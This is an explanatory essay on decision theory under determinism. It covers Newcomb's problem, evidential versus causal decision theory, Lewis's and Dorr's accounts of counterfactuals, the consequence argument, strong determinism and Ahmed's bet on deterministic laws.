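# Can an agent's choices change the laws of nature in its own model of the world?

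## What an agent must hold fixed when it compares its options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The agent (usually a person in philosophers' examples) supposes that it takes each option in turn, works out how things would go, and compares the results. It takes only one option, so the other suppositions are contrary to fact. A natural rule for making these suppositions is to vary what the choice would affect and hold everything else fixed. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella leaves open whether she gets wet, but keeps the weather, yesterday's forecast, and the law of gravitation the same for both options.

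The rule faces a problem if the laws of nature are deterministic. The laws and the state of the world long before the agent existed then determine which option it takes, so the agent can't suppose that it takes a different one while holding both fixed. The problem is partly about what sentences with "if" mean, but it also bears on action. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, discusses bets that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised in 2013 and 2014. In these bets, an agent that follows causal decision theory, which many regard as the best theory of rational choice, seems to choose the wrong option because of what it holds fixed.

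### Determinism and counterfactuals

In philosophy, a "possible world" is a complete way that things could be, from the beginning of time to the end. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) defines laws as deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike throughout all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it. Two such worlds can't, for example, match until noon and then differ. So the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time, including earlier times. Determinism in this sense doesn't imply that anyone could predict the future.

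A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". McNamara uses an example that goes back to Frank Jackson to show why such statements are hard to judge. Fred teeters on the edge of a tall building's roof, then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another disagrees, saying that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below him, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Both seem to have a point, but their statements contradict each other if they concern the same supposition.

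The usual explanation is that they don't. The first onlooker keeps the scene below Fred as it was, with no net, and changes only what Fred does. The second keeps Fred's wish to live and changes the scene to suit it. Letting earlier events differ when one supposes a different later event is called backtracking, and Lewis noticed that people tend to mark it in their grammar. They slip from "there would have been a net" to "there would *have to* have been a net". (Jackson himself was less generous to the second onlooker. He thought that such a speaker had mixed up two kinds of conditional and that the statement, read as a counterfactual, was false.)

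Most of this literature relies on the semantics for counterfactuals that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the closest A-world, meaning the world most like the actual one among those where A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* states that making A true along with C must take less of a departure from actuality than making A true without C. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on which respects of likeness count. For ordinary, non-backtracking counterfactuals, McNamara starts by requiring the closest world to match the actual one in all particular matters of fact before A and to obey the actual laws. In Fred's case, the first condition rules out a net and the second means he falls at the usual speed, so he dies.

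A deliberating agent needs this standard reading. Suppose that Fred, still on the edge, reasoned that he would only ever jump onto a net, so if he jumped now there would be a net. He would then conclude that jumping is safe. Each step has some appeal as backtracking, but his jumping would do nothing to put a net there. Lewis observes that people reason from a supposition about the present using whatever they know about the past. If he were acting otherwise just now, he writes, he would be avenging a wrong that someone did him last year, and it would be absurd to ask whether the wrong would then still have taken place.

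### Newcomb's problem and two ways to weigh an option

How much depends on the reading comes out most clearly in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb invented. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced it to philosophers. It involves a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices. In front of the agent stand two boxes. A transparent one contains 1,000 dollars. An opaque one contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday the predictor forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. The payoffs in dollars are these:

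| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the agent values each additional dollar equally.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option should be judged by how good the world can be expected to be, given the evidence that one takes it. Its standard form comes from Richard Jeffrey. Write Cr for the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and v(O) for the value of an outcome O. The evidential value of an option A is then

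V(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × v(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and Cr(O | A) is the credence in O conditional on A. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is in it:

V(opaque box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So according to EDT, the agent should leave the 1,000 dollars behind. With these payoffs, this holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent reliable.

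Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news". The million is either there or not there, and leaving money on the table doesn't change which. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option should be judged by what it can be expected to cause, with everything outside its influence held fixed. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, building on a suggestion of Stalnaker's, gave it a formula that differs from Jeffrey's in one place:

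U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × v(O)

Here A □→ O abbreviates "if the agent were to do A, O would result". Credence in an outcome conditional on the act has given way to credence in a counterfactual. On the standard reading, the contents of the opaque box would be the same whatever the agent did now. So if p is her credence that the million is there, then p is also her credence that she would get 1,000,000 by taking one box, and that she would get 1,001,000 by taking both:

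U(opaque box only) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever p is. The value of p depends on what the agent expects to do. If she thinks either choice equally likely, p is 0.5, and the utilities are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. If she is almost certain that she will take both, p is about 0.01, and the utilities are about 10,000 and 11,000. She may well regret being the sort of person who takes both boxes, but taking one would still cost her 1,000 dollars.

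On a backtracking reading of the same formula, the predictor would have foreseen whatever the agent did. Her credence that she would find the million if she took one box is then 0.99, and her credence that she would find it if she took both is 0.01, so CDT's expected values match EDT's. The two theories differ here because CDT holds the past fixed. Philosophers disagree about which theory gets the case right. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

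Gibbard and Harper's formula is limited by its assumption that there is always a fact about which outcome an option would lead to. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose an agent can pay 100 dollars for a bet that pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. The coin is chancy, so perhaps neither "if she bought the bet, she would win" nor "if she bought it, she would lose" is true. Her credence in each is then zero, so the formula's sum is zero, and it rates this terrible bet as equal to keeping her money.

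Lewis's version avoids this by working with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on its present options, and where there is chance, it gives chances. In the coin case K includes the claim that if she bought the bet, she would have an even chance of ending up 99 or 100 dollars poorer, which makes buying it worth minus 99.50. In general:

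U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A & K)

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses, and V(A & K) is the value of taking A if K is true. The theory is causal because the credence in K is not conditional on A. Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses. On the first, the opaque box contains the million, so taking only that box would yield 1,000,000 and taking both would yield 1,001,000. On the second, the opaque box is empty, and the yields would be 0 and 1,000. If the agent has credence p in the first hypothesis, the utilities are the same as before. Gallow shows that Lewis's formula and Gibbard and Harper's always agree when each option has a determinate outcome, given some assumptions about how finely one describes outcomes.

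Brian Skyrms defended the same formula but understood the hypotheses differently, as maximally specific propositions about the factors that are outside the agent's influence and causally relevant to the outcomes of its actions. The state of the world a million years ago and the laws of nature both look like such factors. But a hypothesis that includes a complete description of the past and a set of deterministic laws is consistent with only one option.

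### Four claims that cannot all be true

According to the blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, the facts outside an agent's control are not closed under logical consequence. The agent controls neither the distant past nor the laws, but together they entail what it does next, which it does seem to control.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns the difficulty into a formal argument, and Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, recasts it as a set of claims that are each plausible and jointly inconsistent. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, that nothing ever violates them, and that an agent who could apparently have raised its hand keeps it down. Then consider:

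1. *Laws.* Had the agent chosen otherwise, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. *Past.* Had the agent chosen otherwise, the distant past would have been the same.
3. *Difference.* Had the agent chosen otherwise, something would have been different.
4. *Closure.* Whatever follows from what would have been the case, had the agent chosen otherwise, would also have been the case.

The first claim is hard to give up because such decisions don't seem to bear on physics at all. Gallow gives the example of a reader who might have skipped his paper. It would be odd if that choice had had "profound implications for our best theories of fundamental physics". Past rests on the idea that nobody can now influence what has already happened, which is also the idea behind taking both boxes. Difference hardly seems to need defending, since at least the hand would have been up. People rely on Closure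 whenever they work out what follows from a supposition. For example, if Fred would have landed on the pavement, and landing on the pavement entails landing on something, then he would have landed on something.

The conflict takes five steps.

1. Pick any true proposition P. It can be about anything, including the agent's hand.
2. By determinism, there is no possible world in which the distant past is the same, no law is broken and P is false. So the sameness of the past and the absence of any breach together entail P.
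3. By Laws and Past, both of these conditions would have held if the agent had chosen otherwise.
4. By Closure, P would therefore have been true as well.
5. P was an arbitrary truth, so every truth would have stayed true and nothing would have been different, which contradicts Difference.

If P is the proposition that the hand stays down, the result is that had the agent raised its hand, its hand would have stayed down. (The argument also relies on a background principle, that a possible supposition never leads both to some claim and to that claim's negation. In a letter to Jonathan Bennett, Lewis sketched a semantics that gives up this principle along with Closure and so keeps the other three, though he didn't endorse it.)

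There are at least four ways out, one for each claim. Lewis denies Laws and holds that if the agent had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same until a local miracle, a small event that violates the actual laws, led to the different act. Dorr denies Past and holds that the laws would have been intact but the world's microscopic history would have been slightly different all the way back. One can also deny Difference and accept that in a deterministic world nothing depends on what anyone chooses. Gallow denies Closure, using a theory of counterfactuals related to the idea of an intervention, which sets the choice from outside and leaves the rest of the causal order alone. *Decision-making under determinism* suggests that decision theorists could instead stop evaluating an option by looking at possible situations in which the agent takes it.

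### How much credence in determinism it takes

Lewis and Dorr do not think quantum mechanics has ruled out determinism. In 1979, Lewis agreed that the theory's success was the best reason to believe in indeterminism, but thought the reason "none too good" until the theory could give a satisfactory account of measurement. In 2016, Dorr called determinism a live possibility that many physicists and philosophers of physics take quite seriously.

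The agent doesn't have to settle this, because expected utility is an average over everything to which the agent gives some credence. Suppose that its credence in deterministic laws is 0.2. Then the utility of any option A splits into two parts:

U(A) = 0.2 × U(A, if the laws are deterministic) + 0.8 × U(A, if they are not)

To fill in the first part, the agent has to know what would happen if it did A in a deterministic world, including deterministic worlds where it actually does something else. This is where the four claims conflict. An agent can skip this calculation only if it gives determinism zero credence, and it's hard to see what evidence would justify that much confidence while physics is unfinished.

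Some philosophers hold that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world, and they may say that deliberation there has no point, so the first part can be ignored. Denying Difference would have much the same effect. If nothing would have been different whatever the agent did, all its options tie in the deterministic worlds, and the other 0.8 determines the ranking. But an agent who is certain of determinism would have no ranking at all. Gallow adds that counterfactuals matter outside deliberation too. Many good scientific explanations cite facts about how one thing depends on another, and an explanation can be good whether or not anyone involved is free. Dorr makes a similar point with dominoes. People who know how the dominoes stand in a simple deterministic world are very good at working out which of them would ring a bell if they fell, and it isn't plausible that all this reasoning is mistaken.

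For most decisions, it makes no difference whether the agent gives up Laws or Past. If she had picked up the umbrella, it would have been raining and she would have stayed dry, whether the change came from a tiny breach of law in her brain or from a slightly different arrangement of particles in the early universe. The choice between Laws and Past matters when her payoff depends on the laws or on the exact state of the distant past.

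## A hand that was determined to stay down: a broken law or a different past

A woman in a deterministic world keeps her hand in her lap at noon. Lewis holds that if she had raised it, a law of nature would have been broken, while Dorr holds that the past would instead have been at least slightly different.

### Lewis's small miracle

On Lewis's account, the world in which she raises her hand unfolds like this:

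1. Until shortly before noon, everything is exactly as it actually was, down to the position of every particle.
2. Then a small event occurs that the actual laws rule out. A few extra neurons fire in her brain, say.
3. From there on, everything obeys the actual laws. The neurons set off others, she decides to raise her hand, and the hand goes up.

The event is a miracle only in the sense that it violates the actual laws. The supposed world has slightly different laws, and nothing in that world violates them.

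Lewis didn't simply stipulate this. He derived it from a general ranking of how close possible worlds are to the actual one, which he published in 1979. These considerations count, in order of importance:

1. avoiding big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws
2. making the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible
3. avoiding even small, local violations of the actual laws
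4. securing approximate likeness in particular facts, which counts for little or nothing

If a world has no violations of law but differs from ours at noon, determinism implies that it differs from ours at every time, so it never matches ours perfectly. A world with one small miracle can match ours perfectly until the miracle happens. That world is closer to ours, because perfect match ranks above avoiding small violations. A later miracle makes the period of perfect match longer. But if history stayed the same right up to noon, the hand would be in her lap at one instant and in the air at the next, which would be a big violation. The miracle therefore comes a little before noon, which leaves time for the hand to rise in the normal way.

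The ranking doesn't use the notions of earlier or later. Lewis didn't want to rule out backward causation by definition, so he hoped that the difference between past and future would emerge from the facts. He therefore had to explain why we shouldn't look for a world that differs from ours before noon and matches it perfectly afterwards. He answered that events leave a great many traces. A raised hand scatters light, stirs the air and leaves memories, and so does a hand that stays down. A miracle that brought the two histories together after noon would have to correct all these traces at once, so it would be enormous.

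### The egg that nobody cracked

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, written for a conference in 2000, Elga argues that Lewis was wrong about the size of that miracle. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg has cooked. Lewis wants the closest world in which she doesn't crack it to be one where a few extra neurons fire just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. The rival is a world with a different past and a miracle at 8:05, after which everything is as it actually was.

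By 8:05 the actual world contains cooked egg in the pan, Gretta's memory of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's videotape. If Gretta never cracked the egg, it seems that none of these would exist just before 8:05, so the rival's miracle would have to manufacture them all. Elga shows how to do without this by running history backwards. (He assumes Newton's laws for simplicity, but says that the argument carries over to more sophisticated deterministic laws.)

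1. Take the state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. The previous five minutes then play out in reverse. The egg uncooks by giving up heat to the pan. Vibrations in the metal and waves in the air converge on the egg, throw it upwards and press it back into its shell.
2. This takes extraordinary coordination among the particles. Many states have the same temperatures, pressures and other large-scale features as the reversed one, but only a minute proportion of them lead to an uncooking egg. They lie scattered in tiny specks and thin strands, so in almost all of the neighbouring states the egg just sits in the pan and cools.
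3. It should therefore be enough to move a few molecules in the pan. They hit their neighbours in slightly the wrong way, the neighbours disturb others, and the converging waves never form.
4. Now reverse all the velocities again. The result is the actual state of the world at 8:05, except for a few molecules. But the history that lawfully leads up to it contains an egg sitting in a pan, and no cracking.

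So the rival world needs only a small miracle, in which those few molecules jump to their actual positions at 8:05. Before the miracle, this world already contains all the traces of the egg being cracked, including Gretta's memory of cracking it, but they are all misleading because nobody cracked it. The egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of rotten slime, gradually became less rotten, and warmed up in the last few minutes before 8:05.

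Each of the two worlds now has one small miracle, and each matches ours perfectly either before or after it. Lewis's ranking gives no reason to prefer the one he wanted. If the universe has more time ahead of it than behind it, the ranking even seems to favour the wrong one. It would then imply that if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, there would still have been a cooked egg in the pan at 8:05.

The weak point is step 3, an empirical claim that Elga makes plausible but doesn't prove. Whether a change to a few molecules spreads far enough depends on how strongly the parts of the system interact. He thinks they interact strongly enough in many everyday processes, including milk mixing into coffee, glass shattering and balloons popping. This counts against Lewis's ranking, but someone can still hold that the past would have been the same until a late, small miracle. She has to state that suppositions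 hold the past fixed, and find another explanation of why they do. Dorr observes that many philosophers accept Lewis's verdicts about particular cases while disputing the theory he derived them from.

### Being able to break a law

If the woman's raising her hand would have taken a miracle, it's natural to wonder whether she was able to raise it. Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument concludes that in a deterministic world nobody is able to do anything other than what they actually do. One version of it runs as follows:

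1. Nobody can now make a true description of the distant past false.
2. Nobody can make a law of nature false.
3. If someone can't make either of two propositions false, she can't make false what the two together entail.
4. In a deterministic world, the description of the distant past and the laws together entail that the woman's hand stays down.
5. So she can't make it false that her hand stays down, which is to say that she can't raise it.

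Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). As Dorr presents it, the reply distinguishes two senses of being able to make a proposition false. In the weak sense, someone can do this if she is able to do something and the proposition would be false if she did it. In the strong sense, her act must also be, or cause, an event inconsistent with the proposition. A person who could throw a stone faster than light could break a law in the strong sense, because the stone's flight would itself violate the law.

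Lewis claims only the weak ability for the woman. If she had raised her hand, a miracle would have broken a law before she acted. Her act wouldn't have been the miracle or caused it, and the act and its effects would have followed lawfully. So she has no power to bring about events that the laws forbid.

This answers the version above. In the strong sense, the first two premises are true but the third is false, as Dorr shows with an example. Polly's arm is down, though she can raise it. Quentin is asleep, and Polly has no control over that. So it is true that Quentin is asleep, and also true that Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake. Nothing Polly can do would be or cause an event inconsistent with either proposition alone. But together they entail that her arm stays down, and she can make that false. In the weak sense, the second premise is false if Lewis is right about counterfactuals,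 so neither sense makes all the premises true.

Dorr thinks the argument has a stronger version. Call a truth out of someone's hands if it would still have been true no matter which of her available actions she had taken. The third premise then becomes very hard to deny, because it follows from Closure, the last of the four claims that can't all be true. The distant past and the laws both seem to be out of everyone's hands. To resist the argument, Lewis has to insist that the laws are not. His support for that has to come from his account of what would have happened. His distinction between the two senses only makes the result easier to accept, by separating it from a power to perform miracles.

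Dorr's objection to the consequence argument is different. The argument has the same structure as the puzzle of the four claims, which doesn't mention ability. Almost everyone accepts Difference, so they have to reject Laws, Past or Closure. They then can't accept the matching premise about ability just because it sounds obvious. Van Inwagen's side needs a separate reason to accept it, such as an argument that people can only do what is compatible with the laws. Dorr's objection removes much of the reason for thinking that nobody in a deterministic world can act otherwise, though it doesn't show that anyone can.

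### Frank's glass of water

Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns an imaginary philosopher of physics named Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a simple, deterministic law L. L is true. In a public debate, Nancy maintains that L has occasional exceptions. Nobody has put a glass of water on Frank's lectern. If Lewis is right, then if someone had, a law would have been broken and L would have been false. This implies that if someone had given Frank a glass of water, he would have been wrong all his life and Nancy right, which is hard to believe.

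Some philosophers, including Marc Lange and Boris Kment, hold that L would still have been a law in that case, but a false one. This view doesn't help Frank, because he devoted his career to the claim that L is true. Another defence is that mentioning Frank's career changes the context, so that listeners start holding L fixed when they normally wouldn't. Dorr finds this implausible, because the claim about the glass seems just as wrong to speakers who don't know what Frank's career was about.

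A more serious worry is that Dorr's own view leads to something equally strange about the past. Suppose that a scholar named Lavinia had devoted her career to a claim about the early universe which, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass on her lectern. If the laws would still have held had there been a glass there, her claim would have been false. But no human being could formulate such a claim in the language of physics, because it would have to give the distances between huge numbers of particles to an absurd number of decimal places. Lavinia could only state it indirectly, by saying that the first million years of history were such as to entail, given L, that this lectern would have no glass on it. Since she would have to describe the early universe in terms of the lectern, it is not surprising that the truth of her claim depends on whether there is a glass there.

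The difference between Frank and Lavinia is therefore one of complexity. A person can believe a simple law and care about it, but can't do the same with an exact description of the early universe. So if there are worlds with extremely complex laws and very simple initial conditions, Dorr would hold their initial conditions fixed and let the laws vary. He also considers a universe that starts out perfectly mirror-symmetric and has laws that keep it so. He is inclined to say that if you had raised your left hand there, your mirror twin would have raised its right, even though neither of you affects the other.

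Dorr also argues from regret. Mary forgets her passport, misses a conference and meets the love of her life at the airport. Once she knows that she would otherwise never have met him, she should be glad she forgot her passport. Now suppose Frank cares most about not having wasted his career, and he comes to accept Lewis's view. Whenever he does something foolish, he can conclude that his life's work would have been a mistake if he hadn't done it. He should then be glad of every foolish thing he does, but learning how counterfactuals work shouldn't be a way to get rid of regret.

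The trouble extends to choice. Frank has bought ten lottery tickets every time he has left the house, and he is 90 per cent sure that he'll do it again. He is certain of L and holds the distant past fixed. Give his career's being sound a value of 1 and its being a mistake a value of 0, and ignore the price of the tickets. If he is going to buy, L would hold if he bought and fail if he didn't. If he isn't going to buy, it's the other way round. Causal decision theory (CDT) then gives:

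U(buy) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

U(don't buy) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

So according to CDT, Frank should buy the tickets because he expects to buy them. Now suppose Nancy becomes convinced of L but wishes it were false, because her career depended on L having exceptions. Her values are the reverse of Frank's, so each option looks better the less she expects to take it. As soon as she leans towards one, the other becomes the better choice according to CDT. She can settle only when she thinks both options are equally likely, and she then stays undecided until she surprises herself by acting.

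None of this would move someone who has wholeheartedly given up the idea that laws can be held fixed. Dorr admits that our reaction to Frank's case may come from that very idea. His point is about cost. People who feel the pull of both Laws and Past might have thought that giving up Laws would only affect odd claims about physics, but it also affects what to say about a glass of water. The arguments about choice have a narrower reach because they assume CDT, and they only apply to people who care whether L is true. (Bets can give anyone a reason to care, whether about the laws or about the past.)

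### A past that differs only in its details

Dorr's answer requires a lawful world in which the woman raises her hand and the past still looks the way it did. Lewis doubted that there is such a world. He wrote that in a world anything like ours, there are "altogether too many opportunities for little differences to give rise to bigger differences". Even a slight change to the early universe may mean that the woman was never born.

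Dorr's reply has two parts. The first concerns how long differences can stay small. Write F(x, p) for the state that the laws produce x units of time after state p, and d for a measure of how much two states differ. In our best deterministic theories, F is continuous, meaning roughly that close enough starting states lead to close results. It follows that for any initial state p, any finite length of time t and any margin ε, however small, every state p′ that is close enough to p satisfies

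d(F(x, p′), F(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t

So if the past is finite, however long, some lawful worlds start out close enough to ours to stay as close as we like until just before noon.

The second part is to show that some of these worlds include a raised hand, and the growth of small differences helps here. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) uses a "shift map" for a related purpose, which suggests a toy version. Imagine that the complete state of a world is an endless row of 0s and 1s, and that its only law is that the row moves one place to the left every second. The inhabitants see only ten digits, through a window. At noon a 0 enters the window, which represents the hand staying down. Suppose it had been a 1 instead. On Lewis's view, the row would have been exactly the same until the last second before noon, when that digit would have changed against the law. On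 Dorr's view, the digit would have been a 1 all along, but nobody would have seen anything different before noon because the digit would have been outside the window. A million seconds before noon, it would have been a million places away.

Real particles interact, so a change to one soon affects the others. Palmer uses billiard balls to show how fast such changes grow. If a ball of radius R travels a distance l between collisions, a small error in its direction grows by a factor of about l/R with each collision. Michael Berry calculated that after around 50 collisions, the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the ball's direction completely uncertain. Lewis was right that small differences don't stay small for long, but this also means that a difference far too small to show up before noon can be large enough a second later to determine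 what happens.

Dorr's most striking example is a room in which the air has spread out evenly. Some states that look just like this one will lead to all the air rushing into a corner. One such state would result if the air started in the corner and spread out, and the velocity of every molecule were then reversed. To argue that such a state could also follow a past that looked like ours, Dorr appeals to what he calls the Independence Conjecture, that the world's large-scale future is approximately independent of its large-scale past, given its present large-scale state. If so, the proportion of states that lead to air in the corner is tiny but about the same among those with a past like ours as among all those that look like the present one. If the air could rush into a corner after such a past, a hand should be able to go up after it too. The firing of neurons behaves like a chance process,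 so Dorr expects that any medically possible pattern of firing could follow within seconds.

The conjecture remains unproven even for toy models. Dorr argues for it on the grounds that the same assumption lies behind some very accurate equations of statistical mechanics. He also accepts that there are exceptions. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, it would have to have been off its actual course for weeks or years, and we might think that astronomers would have seen it and ordered an evacuation. We could accept that, or we could hold fixed what happened on Earth and suppose that unusual arrangements of air molecules kept the comet's light out of every telescope. The second supposition is strange, although it breaks no laws.

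David Albert, Barry Loewer and Douglas Kutach also keep the laws. As Dorr describes their approach, Albert and Loewer hold less of the past fixed than he does. They keep the large-scale state of the world at the time of the act and the "Past Hypothesis", which is roughly a description of the universe's large-scale state at its beginning. The probabilities of statistical mechanics then determine how likely the various histories in between are. This avoids building a difference between past and future into the meaning of "if", as Lewis also aimed to do. But suppose that Atlantis existed and left no large-scale traces. Most of the histories that lead from the early universe to the present large-scale state won't include it. So, oddly, one should be confident that if the woman had raised her hand, Atlantis would never have existed. Dorr avoids this by holding the whole approximate past fixed.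 He then needs a separate account of what makes the past different from the future, and he suggests that the direction in which entropy increases might provide one.

### Does this give her power over the past?

On Dorr's view, if the woman had raised her hand, particles in the early universe would have been in slightly different places. That sounds like backward causation.

Dorr answers that Lewis has the same problem on a smaller scale. On Lewis's view, events in the seconds before noon would have been different too, because the miracle comes before the act. If this dependence of earlier events on later ones isn't causation over a few seconds, it isn't clear why it would be over billions of years.

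Someone could try to avoid the problem by holding the past fixed right up to the act, but even this extreme view has to allow that one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect. Dorr imagines that he was in his kitchen until noon and asks what would have happened if he had begun driving to Princeton then. He would have had to jump instantly from the kitchen to the car, and the shock would probably have made him crash. More miracles could prevent the shock and any other side effects of the jump. But if someone had been filming in the kitchen, the miracles would also have had to change the recording so that it showed an empty room at 11:59. What was on the recording would then depend on whether he began driving at noon, even though his driving doesn't cause what is on the recording.

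Lewis hoped to avoid this problem by saying that the recent past wouldn't depend on the present in any definite way, because the transition might have gone in many ways. Dorr doubts that Lewis's theory allows this. Suppose a bomb goes off and a flimsy building collapses. A tiny miracle just before the explosion could have stopped the bomb. A small miracle could have saved the building despite the explosion only if it had come earlier, because it takes time to move a bomb or prop up a wall. Lewis prefers the latest small miracle, so he has to say that if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have gone off. The explosion would then depend on the collapse in a definite way, though nobody thinks the collapse caused it.

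Dorr can therefore use Lewis's distinction between weak and strong ability just as well as Lewis can. The woman can do something such that, if she did it, the distant past would have been different, but she can't do anything that would cause it to be different. Dorr adds that on many theories, causation depends on large-scale patterns, so we should be cautious about applying the concept to the positions of individual particles. This is a good answer to Lewis, but the result is still just as surprising. Dorr grants that in one important respect his view puts ordinary people in a deterministic world in the same class as gods and time travellers.

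### When the laws allow only one history

Dorr's answer requires the laws to permit more than one initial state. *Strong Determinism* (Chen, 2022) considers laws that permit only one. An ordinary deterministic theory permits many histories, but a strongly deterministic theory permits exactly one, so its laws alone fix everything that happens. The physicist Roger Penrose described the idea in 1989.

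An easy way to get such a theory is to start with Newton's laws for a universe of N particles and add a "law" that states each particle's exact position and momentum at one moment. Chen points out that this extra law, which would consist of 6N numbers, is far too complicated to be a good candidate for a fundamental law. His more serious example, the Everettian Wentaculus, is a version of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe contains many branches where different things happen. It has a deterministic law of motion and a simple law that selects a single initial quantum state.

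In a strongly deterministic world where the woman's hand stays down, there is no lawful world in which it goes up. If we consider only lawful worlds, the standard theory makes every counterfactual about her raising it true, because there is no counterexample. It would be true both that someone would have noticed if she had raised it and that nobody would have. On a simple counterfactual theory of causation, every event would then cause every other event. Chen regards this as an open problem and lists several ways to respond.

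One option is to accept that the relevant suppositions break a law. We can then return to Dorr's different past, keeping the law of motion and changing the initial state a little. But the initial state is now itself a matter of law, so Dorr's world contains a violation just as Lewis's does. We must still choose whether to break the law of motion, shortly before noon and inside one person's head, or the law about the initial state. Dorr's argument from complexity no longer helps him here, because the initial state is simple enough for someone to spend a career studying it. On his account, if there had been a glass of water on that person's lectern, the initial state would have been different and her life's work would have been mistaken. Dorr accepts that such results are unavoidable where the past and the laws are both simple, though he doubts that such a world could contain people unless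 it contained a vast variety of them.

The many-worlds case has that variety, and it allows a different response. Chen suggests using what happens in other branches to represent what could have happened in this one. Dorr mentions a similar possibility for many-worlds theories, that if a person had acted differently, someone else would have had exactly the life she actually has. If the woman had raised her hand, someone else would have kept hers down, and the overall pattern of the universe would have been the same. Neither the laws nor the general character of the past would have to change. But this response requires another branch in which someone like her raises her hand. In a strongly deterministic world with only one branch, a different past would itself require a broken law. And if Chen's theory makes the same predictions as other versions of quantum mechanics, we couldn't find out by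 experiment whether our world is strongly deterministic.

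## Betting on a theory of the laws

Frank cares whether L is true because his career depends on it. Most people have no stake in a deterministic theory of physics, but a bet can give them one. Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, uses such a bet to argue that causal decision theory (CDT) goes against the ideas that made it attractive. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, present the case this way. A scientist is about to publish a paper on whether some system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. Her arguments and experiments all support L, and her credence in it is just short of 1. She has only the conclusion left to write, and there she must either endorse L or deny it. She cares about nothing except being right:

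| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that she should endorse L. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, thinks this judgment should appeal to people before they have settled on a decision theory. He assumes only that her credence in L is above one half and that she is certain her choice has no causal influence on whether L is true. He compares his reasoning to Ahmed's defence of a "causal betting principle". Roughly, suppose someone must bet for or against a proposition, for the same prize either way, and is certain that her choice has no causal influence on whether it is true. She should then bet on whichever side she thinks more likely.

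Causalists have good reason to accept this principle. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem treats the contents of the boxes as settled because her choice doesn't influence them, and L looks at least as settled as those contents.

### How denying comes out ahead

Suppose that the scientist has a credence of 0.99 in L and a credence of 0.9 that she will endorse it, and that she regards the two as independent. (If L is true, then L and the past determine which conclusion she writes, but she has no idea which one.) On Lewis's account, whichever option she doesn't take would have required a local miracle. This gives four cases:

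| | Credence | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 0.891 | she would win | she would win |
| L is true and she denies it | 0.099 | she would lose | she would lose |
| L is false and she endorses it | 0.009 | she would lose | she would win |
| L is false and she denies it | 0.001 | she would lose | she would win |

If L is true and she endorses it, she wins. But if she had denied it, the miracle would have made L false and her denial right. If L is true and she denies it, she loses, but endorsing it would have taken a miracle, so she would have endorsed a falsehood. And if L is false anyway, it would be false whichever option she took, so only denying would win. CDT's utilities are therefore:

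U(endorse) = Cr(L and she endorses) = 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891

U(deny) = Cr(L and she endorses) + Cr(L is false) = 0.891 + 0.01 = 0.901

So according to CDT, she should deny L. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses her credences conditional on each option. Since she regards L as independent of what she will write, these are just her ordinary credences:

V(endorse) = Cr(L is true | she endorses) = 0.99

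V(deny) = Cr(L is false | she denies) = 0.01

CDT's margin of 0.01 doesn't depend on what she expects to do. Suppose she accepts the calculation, and her credence that she will endorse L falls to 0.01. Endorsing is then worth 0.0099 and denying 0.0199, so denying still has the higher value, although she is now almost sure that it will make her wrong.

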